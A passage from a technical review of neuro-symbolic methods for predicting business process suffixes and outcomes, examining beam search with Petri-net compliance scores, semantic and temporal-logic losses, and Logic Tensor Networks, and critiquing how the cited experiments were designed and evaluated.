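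Checking the rules only at the end gives the search no guidance. *ABS* (2025) presents a later beam search method that tracks the state of the rules' automaton at every step, and proves that the method returns a sequence satisfying the rules whenever one exists. This would prevent an endless search, but a sequence that satisfies the rules can still be wrong.

Every tested trace satisfied the rules, so the rules could never exclude the correct suffix. The experiment therefore resembles the allergy example, in which somebody knows a true fact about the case at hand. It gives little evidence about rules written before anyone has seen the cases. It also gives little evidence about rare cases, because the tested traces made up roughly half of the test set.

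*Leveraging Multi-Perspective A-priori Knowledge in Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (Järvpõld, 2018) extended the method to rules about data, such as who performs an activity. For example, if only Dr. Smith can give treatment A and Dr. Smith is ill, the patient will get treatment B from Dr. Brown. Järvpõld reports better predictions than earlier methods on 20 synthetic logs and one real log.

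### Scoring a trace before it is finished

Donadello and colleagues considered the yes-or-no check too strict. It can discard a plausible future because of one broken rule, and predicted traces rarely fit a Petri net perfectly. They replaced it with a compliance score and applied it throughout the search. Each round of their beam search has five steps:

1. A transformer proposes the three likeliest next activities for each candidate.
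2. The software replays each lengthened trace on the Petri net and computes its compliance score C.
3. It multiplies the candidate's previous score by the new activity's combined score, p^(1−w) × C^w.
4. It keeps the three candidates with the highest scores.
5. If the best candidate has reached the end symbol, the search returns it. Otherwise, the next round begins.

The first step limits the rules' influence, because an activity that the network ranks fourth never gets a compliance score and so can't be chosen, however heavily compliance is weighted. In the published pseudocode, the last step similarly drops a finished trace in second or third place, even if it would have scored higher than the trace that the search eventually returns.

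The compliance score comes from token replay, which gave 0.83 for the workshop job that skipped its repair. That job was finished, but most traces in a beam search are not. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, define what happens when a replay stops early. The software adds the token that should have reached the end of the net and counts it as missing, and it counts any token still inside the net as remaining. On a workshop net that permits either Service or Unexpected after Inspect, this gives:

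| Trace so far | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Remaining | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register, Inspect | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Register, Inspect, Service | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Register, Inspect, Test | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

By this definition, even a trace that has followed the net perfectly scores below 1 until it ends. This matters when the network predicts the end too early, as it did on Helpdesk. Ending the job right after Inspect would give a score of 0.67, while continuing correctly with Service would give 0.75. With a rule weight of 0.9, this difference can overturn the network's preference for ending only if its odds are no more than 2.9 to 1. The final check in *An Eye into the Future* would reject this ending outright if a required activity were missing.

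Replay can also be too lenient with very irregular traces, because each deviation adds a token to the net and the extra tokens can make later deviations look legal. Berti and van der Aalst call this token flooding, and their version of replay includes ways to limit it.

The usual alternative to replay is alignment, which finds the complete run of the model that best matches the trace and counts the differences. Berti and van der Aalst describe it as the standard technique, but slow on large logs and complex models. Donadello and colleagues rejected it because it is slower than replay and requires a complete trace. For the unfinished job Register, Inspect, the closest complete run is Register, Inspect, Service, Test, Return, so an alignment would count three activities as skipped although the job has not reached them yet. Replay adds one missing and one remaining token in this example, however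 many activities are still to come.

### Test cases from the second most frequent variant

The synthetic log has nine activities and two main branches, each with a choice between normal execution and the pair of activities Unexpected, Repairing. Donadello and colleagues trained the network on all 1,000 traces, then tested it on the 200 exceptional traces among them. They wrote the background knowledge to describe exactly these exceptions.

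The experiments on the six real logs used a separate test set for each prefix length from 3 to 7. For each group of traces that began with the same activities, the test set contained every trace of the second most frequent variant. The training set was the whole log, including the test traces. The program Split Miner derived a Petri net from the complete test traces, and this net served as the background knowledge.

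In the workshop, all 1,000 jobs begin with Register and then Inspect. With a prefix length of 2, the second most frequent variant is the one with the unplanned repair, so the test set would consist of the 200 exceptional jobs. The Petri net would contain only the path Register, Inspect, Unexpected, Repairing, Test, Return, and would not include Service.

The second most frequent variant could account for 45% of the traces in its group or for 0.1%, so it is not always rare. In Sepsis, where most variants occur only once or twice, the first and second variants in a group may well be equally frequent. The tests therefore mix mildly and extremely uncommon cases, and the averages do not separate them.

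### Large gains on two logs, almost none on three

The baseline was the same network with an ordinary beam search, which corresponds to a rule weight of zero. Donadello and colleagues compared it with the best result from weights between 0.1 and 0.95. The table shows average suffix similarity over all prefix lengths, weighted by the number of test cases at each length.

| Log | Network alone | With the Petri net | Gain |
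|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC 2012 | 0.119 | 0.481 | 0.362 |
| Synthetic | 0.540 | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Helpdesk | 0.585 | 0.686 | 0.101 |
| Sepsis | 0.579 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| BPIC 2013, incidents | 0.561 | 0.576 | 0.015 |
| Road Traffic (traffic fines) | 0.229 | 0.233 | 0.004 |
| BPIC 2013, closed problems | 0.557 | 0.558 | 0.001 |

The gains were concentrated in a few prefix lengths. On Helpdesk, similarity rose by 0.177 for prefixes of three activities and by at most 0.014 for longer ones. On BPIC 2012, it rose by more than 0.5 for prefixes of three to five activities, but by only about 0.04 for six and seven. Across the 30 combinations of real log and prefix length, similarity rose by at least 0.05 in eight and by no more than 0.005 in nine.

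Much of the 0.362 gain on BPIC 2012 may come from stopping loops, which a much simpler correction might also do. Donadello and colleagues attribute the network's very low baseline there to repeated activities, and their baseline had no loop correction. A Petri net also lowers the score of a trace that keeps repeating activities the net does not allow to repeat. In *An Eye into the Future*, the loop correction alone, without any rules, raised similarity on BPIC 2012 from 0.071 to 0.387, but the two experiments used different networks and test cases, so the figures are not directly comparable. A baseline with the loop correction would have shown how much of the gain came from stopping loops.

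### Why high weights and very rare variants both fail

On Sepsis, similarity rose with the rule weight up to 0.9 and then fell quickly. Donadello and colleagues report a similar trend on the other logs. Their explanation is that a Petri net contains no frequencies, so it cannot by itself distinguish likely variants from unlikely ones.

This explanation fully covers only a weight of 1. At any lower weight, continuations with equal compliance scores stay in the neural network's order. The fall above 0.9 must therefore involve continuations with unequal scores, and token replay can give unequal scores to steps that the net equally permits. Suppose the workshop's net also allowed a step after Inspect that starts two tasks in parallel, putting two tokens into the net instead of one. Under Berti and van der Aalst's definition, the unfinished trace with this step would score 0.675, while the trace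 with Service would score 0.75.

Neither trace has broken a rule, but the difference favours Service. At a weight of 0.9, it could overturn a network preference of up to 2.6 to 1 for the parallel step, and at 0.95, up to 7.4 to 1. Very high weights therefore amplify artifacts of the scoring method as well as real violations. Donadello and colleagues did not test whether this caused the fall, but it would explain why performance drops before the weight reaches 1.

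In the logs with almost no gain, by contrast, Donadello and colleagues found that the second-ranked variants were often far less frequent than the first-ranked ones, so better compliance could not make up the difference. With compliance scores of 0.75 for the rare continuation and 0.50 for the common one, the threshold weight derived earlier is 0.91 at odds of 49 to 1 and 0.94 at 999 to 1. The rarest variants therefore need weights in the range where the method breaks down.

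Short suffixes add to the effect on Road Traffic. With prefixes of four or five activities, similarity was below 0.05 both with and without the Petri net. The neural network was almost always wrong about the few remaining activities, and the Petri net almost never corrected it.

### Knowledge derived from the answers

The most serious objection to the experiment on real logs is that the Petri net was built from the traces it was supposed to predict. Each group of traces with the same prefix contributed only one variant, so every test prefix had exactly one correct suffix. A table of these prefixes and suffixes would have achieved a similarity of 1 without a neural network. The Petri net contains less information than such a table because it merges the variants from all groups into one diagram, but it is still built from the correct answers, which nobody would have when forecasting a running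 case.

The network had also seen every test trace during training. Repeated prefixes are common in process prediction tests, but here the overlap was complete by design. The experiment therefore tests whether the Petri net can recover a pattern that the network has learned but ranks second. It does not cover variants with no training examples.

Choosing the best weight on the test cases makes the gains look larger still. With several weights to choose from, including one as low as 0.1, the best result is unlikely to fall below the baseline, so the absence of losses in the table means little. In practice, someone would have to set the weight before knowing the answers, which is risky when the best values lie close to the point where performance collapses. Donadello and colleagues list a systematic way of choosing the weight as future work.

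The tests include no common cases, so the results cannot show how the Petri net would affect predictions for them. In the workshop, a net without Service can, at a high enough weight, make the predictions for every job follow the exceptional path. Similarity after Inspect rises from 0.5 to 1 on the 200 exceptional jobs, and a test like that of Donadello and colleagues would record this gain. On the 800 normal jobs, similarity falls from 1 to 0.5. The average over all 1,000 jobs drops from 0.9 to 0.6.

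Donadello and colleagues disclosed this design and explained that they wanted to test the situation in which somebody has a good description of the exceptional cases. The public logs don't include one, so the researchers derived it from the test traces. For the synthetic log, they could construct the ideal description themselves.

The experiment can be read as an estimate of what correct knowledge could achieve, and the estimate varies widely between logs. The gains on the synthetic log and Helpdesk show that a graded compliance score can move a beam search from the most frequent continuation to the correct one, provided the network already gives the correct one a reasonable probability. On Sepsis the gain was small, and similarity reached only 0.609 even though Split Miner derived the Petri net from the test traces. A net that doctors had written in advance would probably do no better with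 the same scoring method, unless Split Miner's net described those traces poorly.

The paper presents drift as the main use of its method, when a seasonal change makes a previously uncommon variant frequent. Leaving out the formerly common variants is then more defensible, because few new cases follow them. In the workshop, switching to the exceptional net raises average similarity once more than half of all jobs need the unplanned repair. But somebody must notice the change and have a correct model of the new process. The experiment supplied that model and did not include a log that changed over time.

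Members of the same group have since published a software library, *NeSy4PPM* (2025), that makes a stricter test easier. It can apply background knowledge during the search or as a final filter, and it offers both replay and alignment scores. According to its *Suffix prediction Tutorial*, the library splits a single log by each case's start date. A researcher could therefore derive a process model and choose a weight from earlier cases, then measure the effect on all later cases, both common and rare.

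## Training experiments with temporal rules and noisy data

Rules applied during training can change the probabilities a network gives to continuations, whereas a decoding method can only choose among continuations that already have some probability. Much of the work on training with rules builds on the semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) defined in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*.

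### Semantic loss

The semantic loss penalizes the network during training for giving probability to outputs that a rule forbids. The software adds up the probabilities of all outputs the rule permits. If the sum is P, the loss is −ln(P). The loss is zero when forbidden outputs receive no probability, and it grows as they receive more.

Suppose only Service or Unexpected may follow Inspect, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to Service, 0.1 to Unexpected and 0.2 to Return. The semantic loss is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. Moving the 0.2 to either Service or Unexpected would reduce the loss to zero, because the loss does not depend on which permitted output is correct.

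The semantic loss alone would move most of the 0.2 to Service. The network computes its probabilities from a score for each activity, and training on the semantic loss raises each permitted activity's score in proportion to its current probability, so Service's score rises seven times as fast as Unexpected's. A rule that permits both continuations can therefore strengthen the common one, unless the training examples counteract this.

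Xu and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. With 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, the rule raised accuracy from 78% to 98%. When all images were labelled, the rule made practically no difference, because the network's predictions already satisfied it on the training data. Process predictors resemble the second case, since the log contains the true next activity at every step.

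With fully labelled data, the semantic loss helped more when the output had many interdependent parts. In one task, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path through a small grid. The semantic loss raised the share of predictions that formed a valid path from 7% to 70% and the share that were entirely correct from 6% to 29%, so more than half of the valid paths were still wrong. The network's accuracy on individual edges fell from 86% to 83%.

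P is much harder to compute for a sequence predictor. Xu and colleagues' networks give each part of the output an independent probability, which lets the software reuse partial sums, but in a sequence predictor each probability depends on all earlier activities. With 16 activities and ten steps, there are about a trillion possible sequences. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) avoids summing over all of them by generating one sequence and estimating P from small variations on it. Mezini and colleagues use two other approximations, a local loss computed one step ahead and a global loss computed from samples of whole sequences.

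### One step ahead or a whole suffix

Mezini and colleagues first turn the rules into a single automaton. For the rule "every a is eventually followed by b", the automaton works like the one for the workshop's repair rule, with four states: no b due, b due, success and failure. It can't leave success or failure, so anything the network generates after the end symbol has no effect. A trace that never ends counts as non-compliant.

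The software also marks every state from which success has become impossible. With this rule, the only such state is failure.

The local loss penalises the probability that the next symbol leads to one of these states. In Mezini and colleagues' worked example for the a-and-b rule, the probability v of an irreversible violation is about 7%, so the loss, −ln(1 − v), is about 0.077. Only the end symbol can violate this rule irreversibly, so the local loss discourages the network from ending too soon but doesn't directly favour any other activity.

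For the global loss, the network completes a prefix several times, and the software estimates the share of completed traces that comply. The loss is −ln of that share. In the worked example, the network generates three traces of four symbols each:

- a, b, b, b
- a, c, b, end
- a, a, end, b

Only the second sequence complies. The first has met every requirement for a b but has not ended, and the third ends while a b is still required. The compliant share is therefore 1/3, which would give a loss of 1.10.

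### Samples that training can adjust

Training calculates how a small change in the network would change the loss. Ordinary sampling prevents this, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the sampled activity the same and occasionally switches it to another. Feeding the probabilities back into the network would avoid these jumps, but the network has learned from single activities and might respond unpredictably to a mixture such as 80% Service and 20% Unexpected. The local loss does not require sampling because it uses the next-step probabilities directly.

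For the global loss, Mezini and colleagues use the method in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). It builds on an exact sampling method, which *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) breaks into two steps. The first is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each activity and compute −ln(−ln(u)). The second is to add each result to the logarithm of that activity's probability and pick the activity with the highest total.

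Gumbel-Softmax replaces the final pick with shares that sum to one, which it computes from the totals divided by a temperature. Suppose Service has a probability of 0.8 and Unexpected 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are −0.41 and 0.64, so Unexpected would be picked. At a temperature of 1, the sample is 74% Unexpected and 26% Service. At 0.5 it is 89% Unexpected, and at 0.1 it is almost entirely Unexpected. The shares change smoothly with the network's probabilities, and a low temperature keeps them close to a definite choice.

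The automaton must then accept slightly mixed symbols. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes how to build it as a layer of a neural network, which keeps a probability for each state instead of one current state. The first trace of the example, mostly a, b, b, b, gives these values:

| After symbol | No b due | b due | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly a) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (mostly b) | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
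| 3 (mostly b) | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 (mostly b) | 0.73 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The second symbol had an 8% probability of being the end symbol, which added 0.08 to the probability of failure because a b was almost certainly due. The fourth had a 20% probability of being the end symbol, which added 0.17 to the probability of success. The three traces have success probabilities of 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02, which average 0.33, so the global loss is about 1.11. The first trace has a low success probability mainly because it has not ended. The global loss is therefore lower when traces finish within the allowed number of steps as well as obey the rule.

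### Clean test traces, corrupted training traces

Mezini and colleagues tested both losses on Sepsis, the closed-problems log of BPIC 2013 and the travel-permit log of BPIC 2020. They trained on the earliest 80% of each log and tested on the rest. As in the decoding experiments, they mined the rules from the test set, which gave the method unfair access to the answers. The rules in *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (2026) also come from an event log, but through decision mining, which extracts the conditions behind choices in a process.

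Each mined rule held in at least 85% of the test traces. The researchers then filtered the training and test sets, removing every trace that broke any rule. This left 818 traces in BPIC 2013, whose full closed-problems log has 1,487.

Next, they replaced 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the activity labels in the training traces with other labels chosen at random. A single wrong label can break a rule, so at 40% noise only about 4% of the Sepsis training traces and 5% of those in BPIC 2020 still obeyed all the rules, compared with 35% in BPIC 2013, which had far fewer rules. They added no noise to the test traces, so every test trace obeyed the rules. Any training trace that broke a rule did so because of the noise.

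The researchers trained each network 15 times per setting and had it complete prefixes of about half the median trace length. The original paper used LSTMs; a 2026 revision added transformers and compared a range of rule weights. The table shows satisfaction rate and suffix similarity, in that order, for the LSTM with greedy selection and the global loss. The rule weight is the share of the total loss given to the rules, or 1 − α in the paper's notation.

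| Log and noise level | No rules | Rule weight 0.15 | Rule weight 0.25 | Rule weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 10% | 85.0% / 73.9% | 99.8% / 72.9% | 100% / 72.9% | 100% / 57.2% |
| Sepsis, 40% | 58.9% / 68.1% | 99.3% / 73.8% | 99.8% / 72.6% | 100% / 55.4% |
| BPIC 2013, 10% | 99.8% / 93.3% | 100% / 93.9% | 100% / 93.9% | 100% / 81.5% |
| BPIC 2013, 40% | 90.5% / 91.1% | 100% / 93.2% | 100% / 81.9% | 100% / 81.3% |
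| BPIC 2020, 10% | 99.6% / 88.6% | 100% / 88.6% | 100% / 88.6% | 100% / 88.6% |
| BPIC 2020, 40% | 79.6% / 85.9% | 99.9% / 86.8% | 100% / 86.9% | 100% / 88.4% |

### Gains under heavy noise

The rules helped most on Sepsis at 40% noise, where satisfaction rose from 58.9% to nearly 100% and similarity rose from 68.1% to about 73% at good settings. The local loss gave almost the same results, with similarity between 71.1% and 72.8% at every weight. The transformer gained less, with satisfaction rising from 63.2% to 95.1% and similarity from 68.3% to 70.8% at a global rule weight of 0.25.

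Networks trained with the global loss also needed fewer passes through the data. The LSTM finished training after roughly 560 to 590 passes, compared with 1,300 to 2,000 without rules. This does not necessarily save computing time, because the network must generate whole suffixes during each pass.

In an earlier experiment, *Enhancing Deep Sequence Generation with Logical Temporal Knowledge*, Umili, Licks and Patrizi found gains on data without added noise, using a version of the global loss with one sample per prefix. They created 25 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 traces that obeyed a random combination of rules about three symbols. The loss brought predicted suffixes closer to the true ones and made them obey the rules more often, while the accuracy of next-activity predictions stayed the same. But the rules were the only regularity they deliberately built into the traces, so learning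 the rules was most of the task.

### Perfect compliance with worse predictions

On BPIC 2013 at 10% noise, the predictions of the network trained without rules already satisfied the rules 99.8% of the time. A global rule weight of 0.75 raised this to 100% but lowered similarity from 93.3% to 81.5%. At the same weight, the transformer's similarity fell from 93.4% to 81.7%.

As noise increased, smaller weights became harmful. At a weight of 0.25, the LSTM's similarity was 93.9% with 10% or 20% noise, 88.1% with 30% and 81.9% with 40%. Satisfaction was 100% in all four cases, so monitoring satisfaction alone would not have revealed the drop in similarity.

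Mezini and colleagues acknowledge that a heavily weighted global loss can reduce similarity, but they write that similarity stays consistent in their main comparison, which used a weight of 0.25. It does not stay consistent on BPIC 2013 at high noise, where the network without rules reached 91.1%.

On Sepsis, a weight of 0.75 lowered the LSTM's similarity by 13 to 17 points at the two noise levels in the table but did not lower the transformer's. On BPIC 2020, even the highest weights barely lowered the LSTM's similarity.

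The local loss was much safer. On BPIC 2013, similarity stayed between 93.1% and 93.8% at every weight and noise level. It failed badly only on Sepsis at 10% noise, where the heaviest weight, 0.95, lowered similarity from 73.9% to 61.1%.

The difference probably arises because the local loss targets only fatal next steps, whereas the global loss rewards any change that makes whole suffixes comply and end in time. A network can achieve that by predicting nearly the same safe suffix for most prefixes. The results on BPIC 2013 fit this explanation because similarity stayed between 81.2% and 81.6% regardless of the noise level when the global rule weight was 0.55 or more. Inspecting the predicted suffixes would show whether this happened.

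### How much the rules leave open

A satisfaction rate of 100% implies correct predictions only if the rules permit a single answer, as in a proper Sudoku puzzle. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a network on Sudoku with their version of the semantic loss, the shares of valid and correct solutions both rose from 22.4% to 28.2%. In another task, the network had to find the minimum-cost path across a game map, but the rule only required the path to be connected. With the loss, 79% of the predicted paths were valid, but only 66% were minimum-cost paths.

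*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 18 tasks. When the rules were correct, the semantic loss changed F1 by 0 to 0.02 on average. The gains were concentrated on tightly constrained tasks such as Sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15.

This may also explain why heavy weights were harmless on BPIC 2020. Its 730 test traces followed only 24 variants, and the researchers mined 56 rules from them, which probably left the network few ways to satisfy the rules and still predict incorrectly. BPIC 2013 had only seven rules. Sepsis had 39, but they permitted at least the 121 variants among its 143 test traces. Mezini and colleagues did not test this directly by varying the number of rules within a log.

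A network can satisfy the repair rule trivially by never predicting Unexpected. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this kind of trivial satisfaction as a shortcut. To detect it, the paper reports how often each part of a rule is satisfied, as well as accuracy. The equivalent check for the workshop would be to count how often the network predicts Unexpected, and how often it does so for the right jobs.

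### Why noise is a poor substitute for rare cases

A network should ignore wrong labels but learn rare variants, and the two can look alike in training data. BPIC 2013 has seven activities, so if 10% noise is spread evenly, each of the six wrong labels replaces the true one about 1.7% of the time. A real variant that occurs in 1.7% of cases would be just as common. Rules can separate the two only if they permit the variant and forbid the error. Rules written only for the normal procedure would forbid both, and training would teach the network to disregard the variant along with the noise.

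The experiment could not detect this harm, because the researchers had removed every trace that broke a rule. They also did not report similarity separately for rare and common variants.

Sepsis nevertheless gives some evidence about rare variants that obey the rules. At least 99 of its 121 test variants occur only once in the test set, so its average similarity mostly reflects unusual sequences. Compared with no rules, the best global setting lowered similarity by 0.8 points at 10% noise but raised it by 2.1 points at 20%, 6.4 at 30% and 5.7 at 40%. At 10% noise, the best local setting only matched the similarity of the network without rules, although it raised rule satisfaction from 85% to 100%. With mostly clean training data, the rules removed the violations without bringing the predicted suffixes closer to the true ones.

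## Training experiments with rules that may be wrong

Mezini and colleagues tested their losses only on traces that obeyed every rule. Many useful rules do not always hold. For example, a hospital's rule that early antibiotics prevent complications after surgery will be wrong for some patients.

Two experiments from 2026 trained process predictors on fallible rules as well as labels. Both used Logic Tensor Networks, which express the labels and the rules in the same logical language. The networks predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient would go to intensive care, instead of the remaining activities in the process.

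### Truth values between 0 and 1

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. Small improvements can then show up during training, which they could not if each statement were either true or false, as in ordinary logic. A neural network supplies the value for a statement such as "this job will need an unplanned repair". The value for "the pump is corroded" can come from the records, as 0 or 1.

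Simple formulas combine the truth values a and b of two statements:

- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- if a, then b: 1 − a + ab

An if-then rule is therefore completely true whenever its condition is false. When its condition is completely true, the rule is exactly as true as its conclusion.

A "for all" statement becomes an average of errors, where a case's error is one minus its truth value:

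1 − (average of errorᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the result is the average truth value. As p grows, large errors have more influence and the result approaches the truth value of the worst case. Therefore, p determines how many exceptions a rule can have before its truth value falls substantially.

### Labels and rules in one objective

Suppose a network forecasts which workshop jobs will need an unplanned repair, and the rule is "if the pump is corroded, the job will need an unplanned repair". The training data contain three jobs, one of which is an exception to the rule:

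| Job | Pump | True outcome | Network's value for "repair" | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corroded | repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | sound | no repair | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | corroded | no repair | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The labels become two "for all" statements, and the rule is a third. With p = 2, their truth values are:

- Every job labelled "repair" needs a repair: 0.70, from job 1 alone.
- No job labelled "no repair" needs one: 1 − √((0.1² + 0.4²) / 2) = 0.71.
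- Every job obeys the pump rule: 1 − √((0.3² + 0² + 0.6²) / 3) = 0.61.

The same formula then combines the three statements into an overall satisfaction of 0.67. The training loss is one minus this number, or 0.33.

For job 3, the label pulls the network's value towards 0 and the rule pulls it towards 1. If the network could set each value freely, the loss would be lowest with 1 for job 1, 0 for job 2 and 0.4 for job 3. The forecast for job 3 would still be correct, since 0.4 is below one half. If a second rule also predicts a repair for job 3, perhaps because the machine is old, the best value rises to 0.57 and the forecast becomes wrong, even though the training data contain the right answer.

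The objective also has a separate "for all" statement for each outcome, so both outcomes count equally however common they are. With 200 repairs and 800 normal jobs, each repair would have four times the weight of a normal job. Logic Tensor Networks can therefore help with a rare outcome even without rules, so a fair test of the rules has to compare training with them to training with the same objective on labels only.

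### How a network can satisfy a rule emptily

A network that never predicts Unexpected satisfies the repair rule because the rule's condition is never true. A network can also satisfy an if-then rule without learning the task by making the conclusion true for every case. Which of these it can do depends on which parts of the rule it controls.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested a rule whose condition and conclusion both depend on the network's predictions. They removed the labels of all sixes from a set of handwritten digits and supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a nine, the original is a six. A network trained with an earlier method, DL2, satisfied the rule on 91% of sixes but recognised none of them. It had learned to satisfy the rule by not classifying the upside-down images as nines.

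The if-then formula helps explain this. Raising the conclusion slightly increases the rule's truth value in proportion to a, and lowering the condition by the same amount increases it in proportion to 1 − b. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has a = b = 0.1, so lowering the condition increases the truth value nine times as much as raising the conclusion.

Lowering the network's confidence in the condition of an if-then rule is often the right correction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) gives the standard example, *all ravens are black*. If an object is not black, the network should predict that it is not a raven, and there are far more non-black objects than ravens. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) reports that in digit experiments, much of the useful learning from if-then rules came from lowering confidence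 in the condition. This correction is wrong in the few cases where the condition is true.

Li and colleagues' remedy learns, for each image, how much weight to give each of the two ways of satisfying the rule. In their experiment, it recognised 98% of the sixes. Takemura and Inoue later reported a similar test in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, using 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data. In that test, Li and colleagues' remedy recognised none of the sixes, while Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92%.

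A Logic Tensor Network in the same test avoided classifying the upside-down sixes as nines in 99.6% of cases but recognised only 7.8% of the sixes. Its accuracy over all digits was 60.5%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained without the rule, so the rule also worsened recognition of labelled digits.

Process rules often take their condition from the records, as the pump rule does. The network cannot change whether a pump is corroded, but it can satisfy the rule by predicting a repair for every job. Every rule that concludes "repair" is then fully satisfied, and only the statement about normal jobs fails. With p = 2, the overall satisfaction of this useless network rises from 0.29 with labels alone to 0.42 with one such rule and 0.65 with six.

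*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a check for rules that are true only because their condition is false. The check reports the share of cases that test the rule, the rule's score on those cases alone, and the score that random data of the same shape would get. In the workshop example, two of the three jobs test the pump rule, and the rule scores 0.53 on those two, compared with 0.61 on all three. The check would miss a network that predicts a repair for every job, because that network would score perfectly on corroded pumps. Detecting such a network requires the error rate on normal jobs.

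### Weighting and pruning the rules

De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, tried to prevent empty satisfaction by giving the rules less weight at first and then discarding some of them. They used three types of rules:

- Control-flow rules concern the order of activities, such as a physical examination after the review of a patient's medical history.
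- Temporal rules concern timing, such as antibiotics within two hours of surgery.
- Payload rules concern other recorded data, such as a higher risk of complications if oxygen saturation falls below 90%.

Experts can write the rules, or software can extract them from the log. The payload rules come from statistical correlations with the outcome, so they are likely to have exceptions.

Translating a rule into logic can introduce further errors. One example formula in the paper covers only patients who developed complications, but requires the network to predict no complications if they received antibiotics within two hours. As written, it contradicts the label of every patient it applies to. Another formula replaces "if a review occurs, an examination must follow" with "a review occurs and an examination follows". This stops cases without a review from satisfying the rule automatically, but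 it also counts all of them as violations.

Training has two stages. For the first five passes through the data, the objective is 0.8 times the satisfaction of the labels plus 0.2 times the satisfaction of the rules. In the workshop example with six rules, this lowers the satisfaction of the network that always predicts a repair from 0.65 to 0.43. The software then gives each rule a pruning score on separate validation data:

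score = mean satisfaction × e^(−λ × variance of satisfaction),

where λ is 1 or 2. It keeps the rules whose score reaches a threshold, and training continues for up to 50 passes with those. In the test on ordinary future cases, the second stage drops the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and uses the standard objective.

The score favours rules that the network satisfies consistently, but these need not be useful rules. Three hypothetical rules illustrate the problem, with λ = 2 and every case either fully satisfying or fully violating the rule:

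| Rule | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to every job, satisfied in 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Applies to 5% of jobs, satisfied in half of those | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0.93 |
| Never applies | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a rule counts as fully satisfied whenever its condition is false, as in the if-then formula, a rule that never applies gets the highest possible score, and a rule about rare cases scores well whether it is right or wrong. For rules that apply often, the score measures agreement with the network's predictions after the first stage. Using the score to filter rules can therefore remove a correct one because the network is wrong.

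### Results on ordinary future cases

De Santis, Park and Zanichelli trained on the earliest 80% of each log and tested on the rest, averaging over five runs. The table shows the LSTM's F1 scores as percentages.

| Log | Plain network | Logic Tensor Network, labels only | All rules, unfiltered | Weighted and pruned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 70.6 | 69.1 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| BPIC 2012 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
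| BPIC 2017 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| Traffic Fines | 66.9 | 67.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 |

The paper's text gives a score of 70.59 for the two-stage method on Sepsis, but its tables list 70.59 as the plain network's score and 75.82 as the two-stage method's.

Adding all the rules without weighting or pruning lowered F1 on every log. On Sepsis, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 21.4%, whereas random guessing between two outcomes would get about half right. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli attribute this to empty satisfaction, and the figures are consistent with a network that gave nearly every patient the same, usually wrong, answer. If one answer is right for 21.4% of patients, always giving it produces a macro-F1 of 17.6%, close to the reported 18.8%. Counting how often each rule's condition and conclusion held would test this explanation directly.

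The two-stage method beat the plain network on all four logs, but the gain was 5.2 points on Sepsis and only 1.3 on the much larger Traffic Fines log. For the transformer, the gain on Traffic Fines was only 0.4 points. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli suggest that rules matter less when the network has many examples.

The transformer's largest gain was on BPIC 2012, where F1 rose from 51.9% to 62.1%. But the Logic Tensor Network trained only on labels already reached 55.4%, so about a third of the gain did not come from the rules. The comparison also does not separate the effects of weighting and pruning, because the two-stage method adds both at once.

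These tests include cases that contradict the rules, in roughly their natural proportion, so they are fairer than tests restricted to traces that follow the rules. On Sepsis, the LSTM's overall accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.4%. Any loss of accuracy on patients who were exceptions to the rules was therefore smaller than the gain on other patients, but its size can't be determined from an average.

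### Test cases chosen because rule and label agree

A second test measured how well the networks handled compliant cases that were scarce in training. The test set combined traces that satisfied both the rules and their labels with a random sample of other traces. In Sepsis, compliant cases made up 4% of the training data and 32% of the test data.

The LSTM's F1 on this test rose from 73.3% without rules to 90.0% with weighted and pruned rules. The LSTM gained 6.4 points on BPIC 2012, 9.3 on BPIC 2017 and 0.8 on Traffic Fines. F1 on Sepsis was only 37.5% with unfiltered rules.

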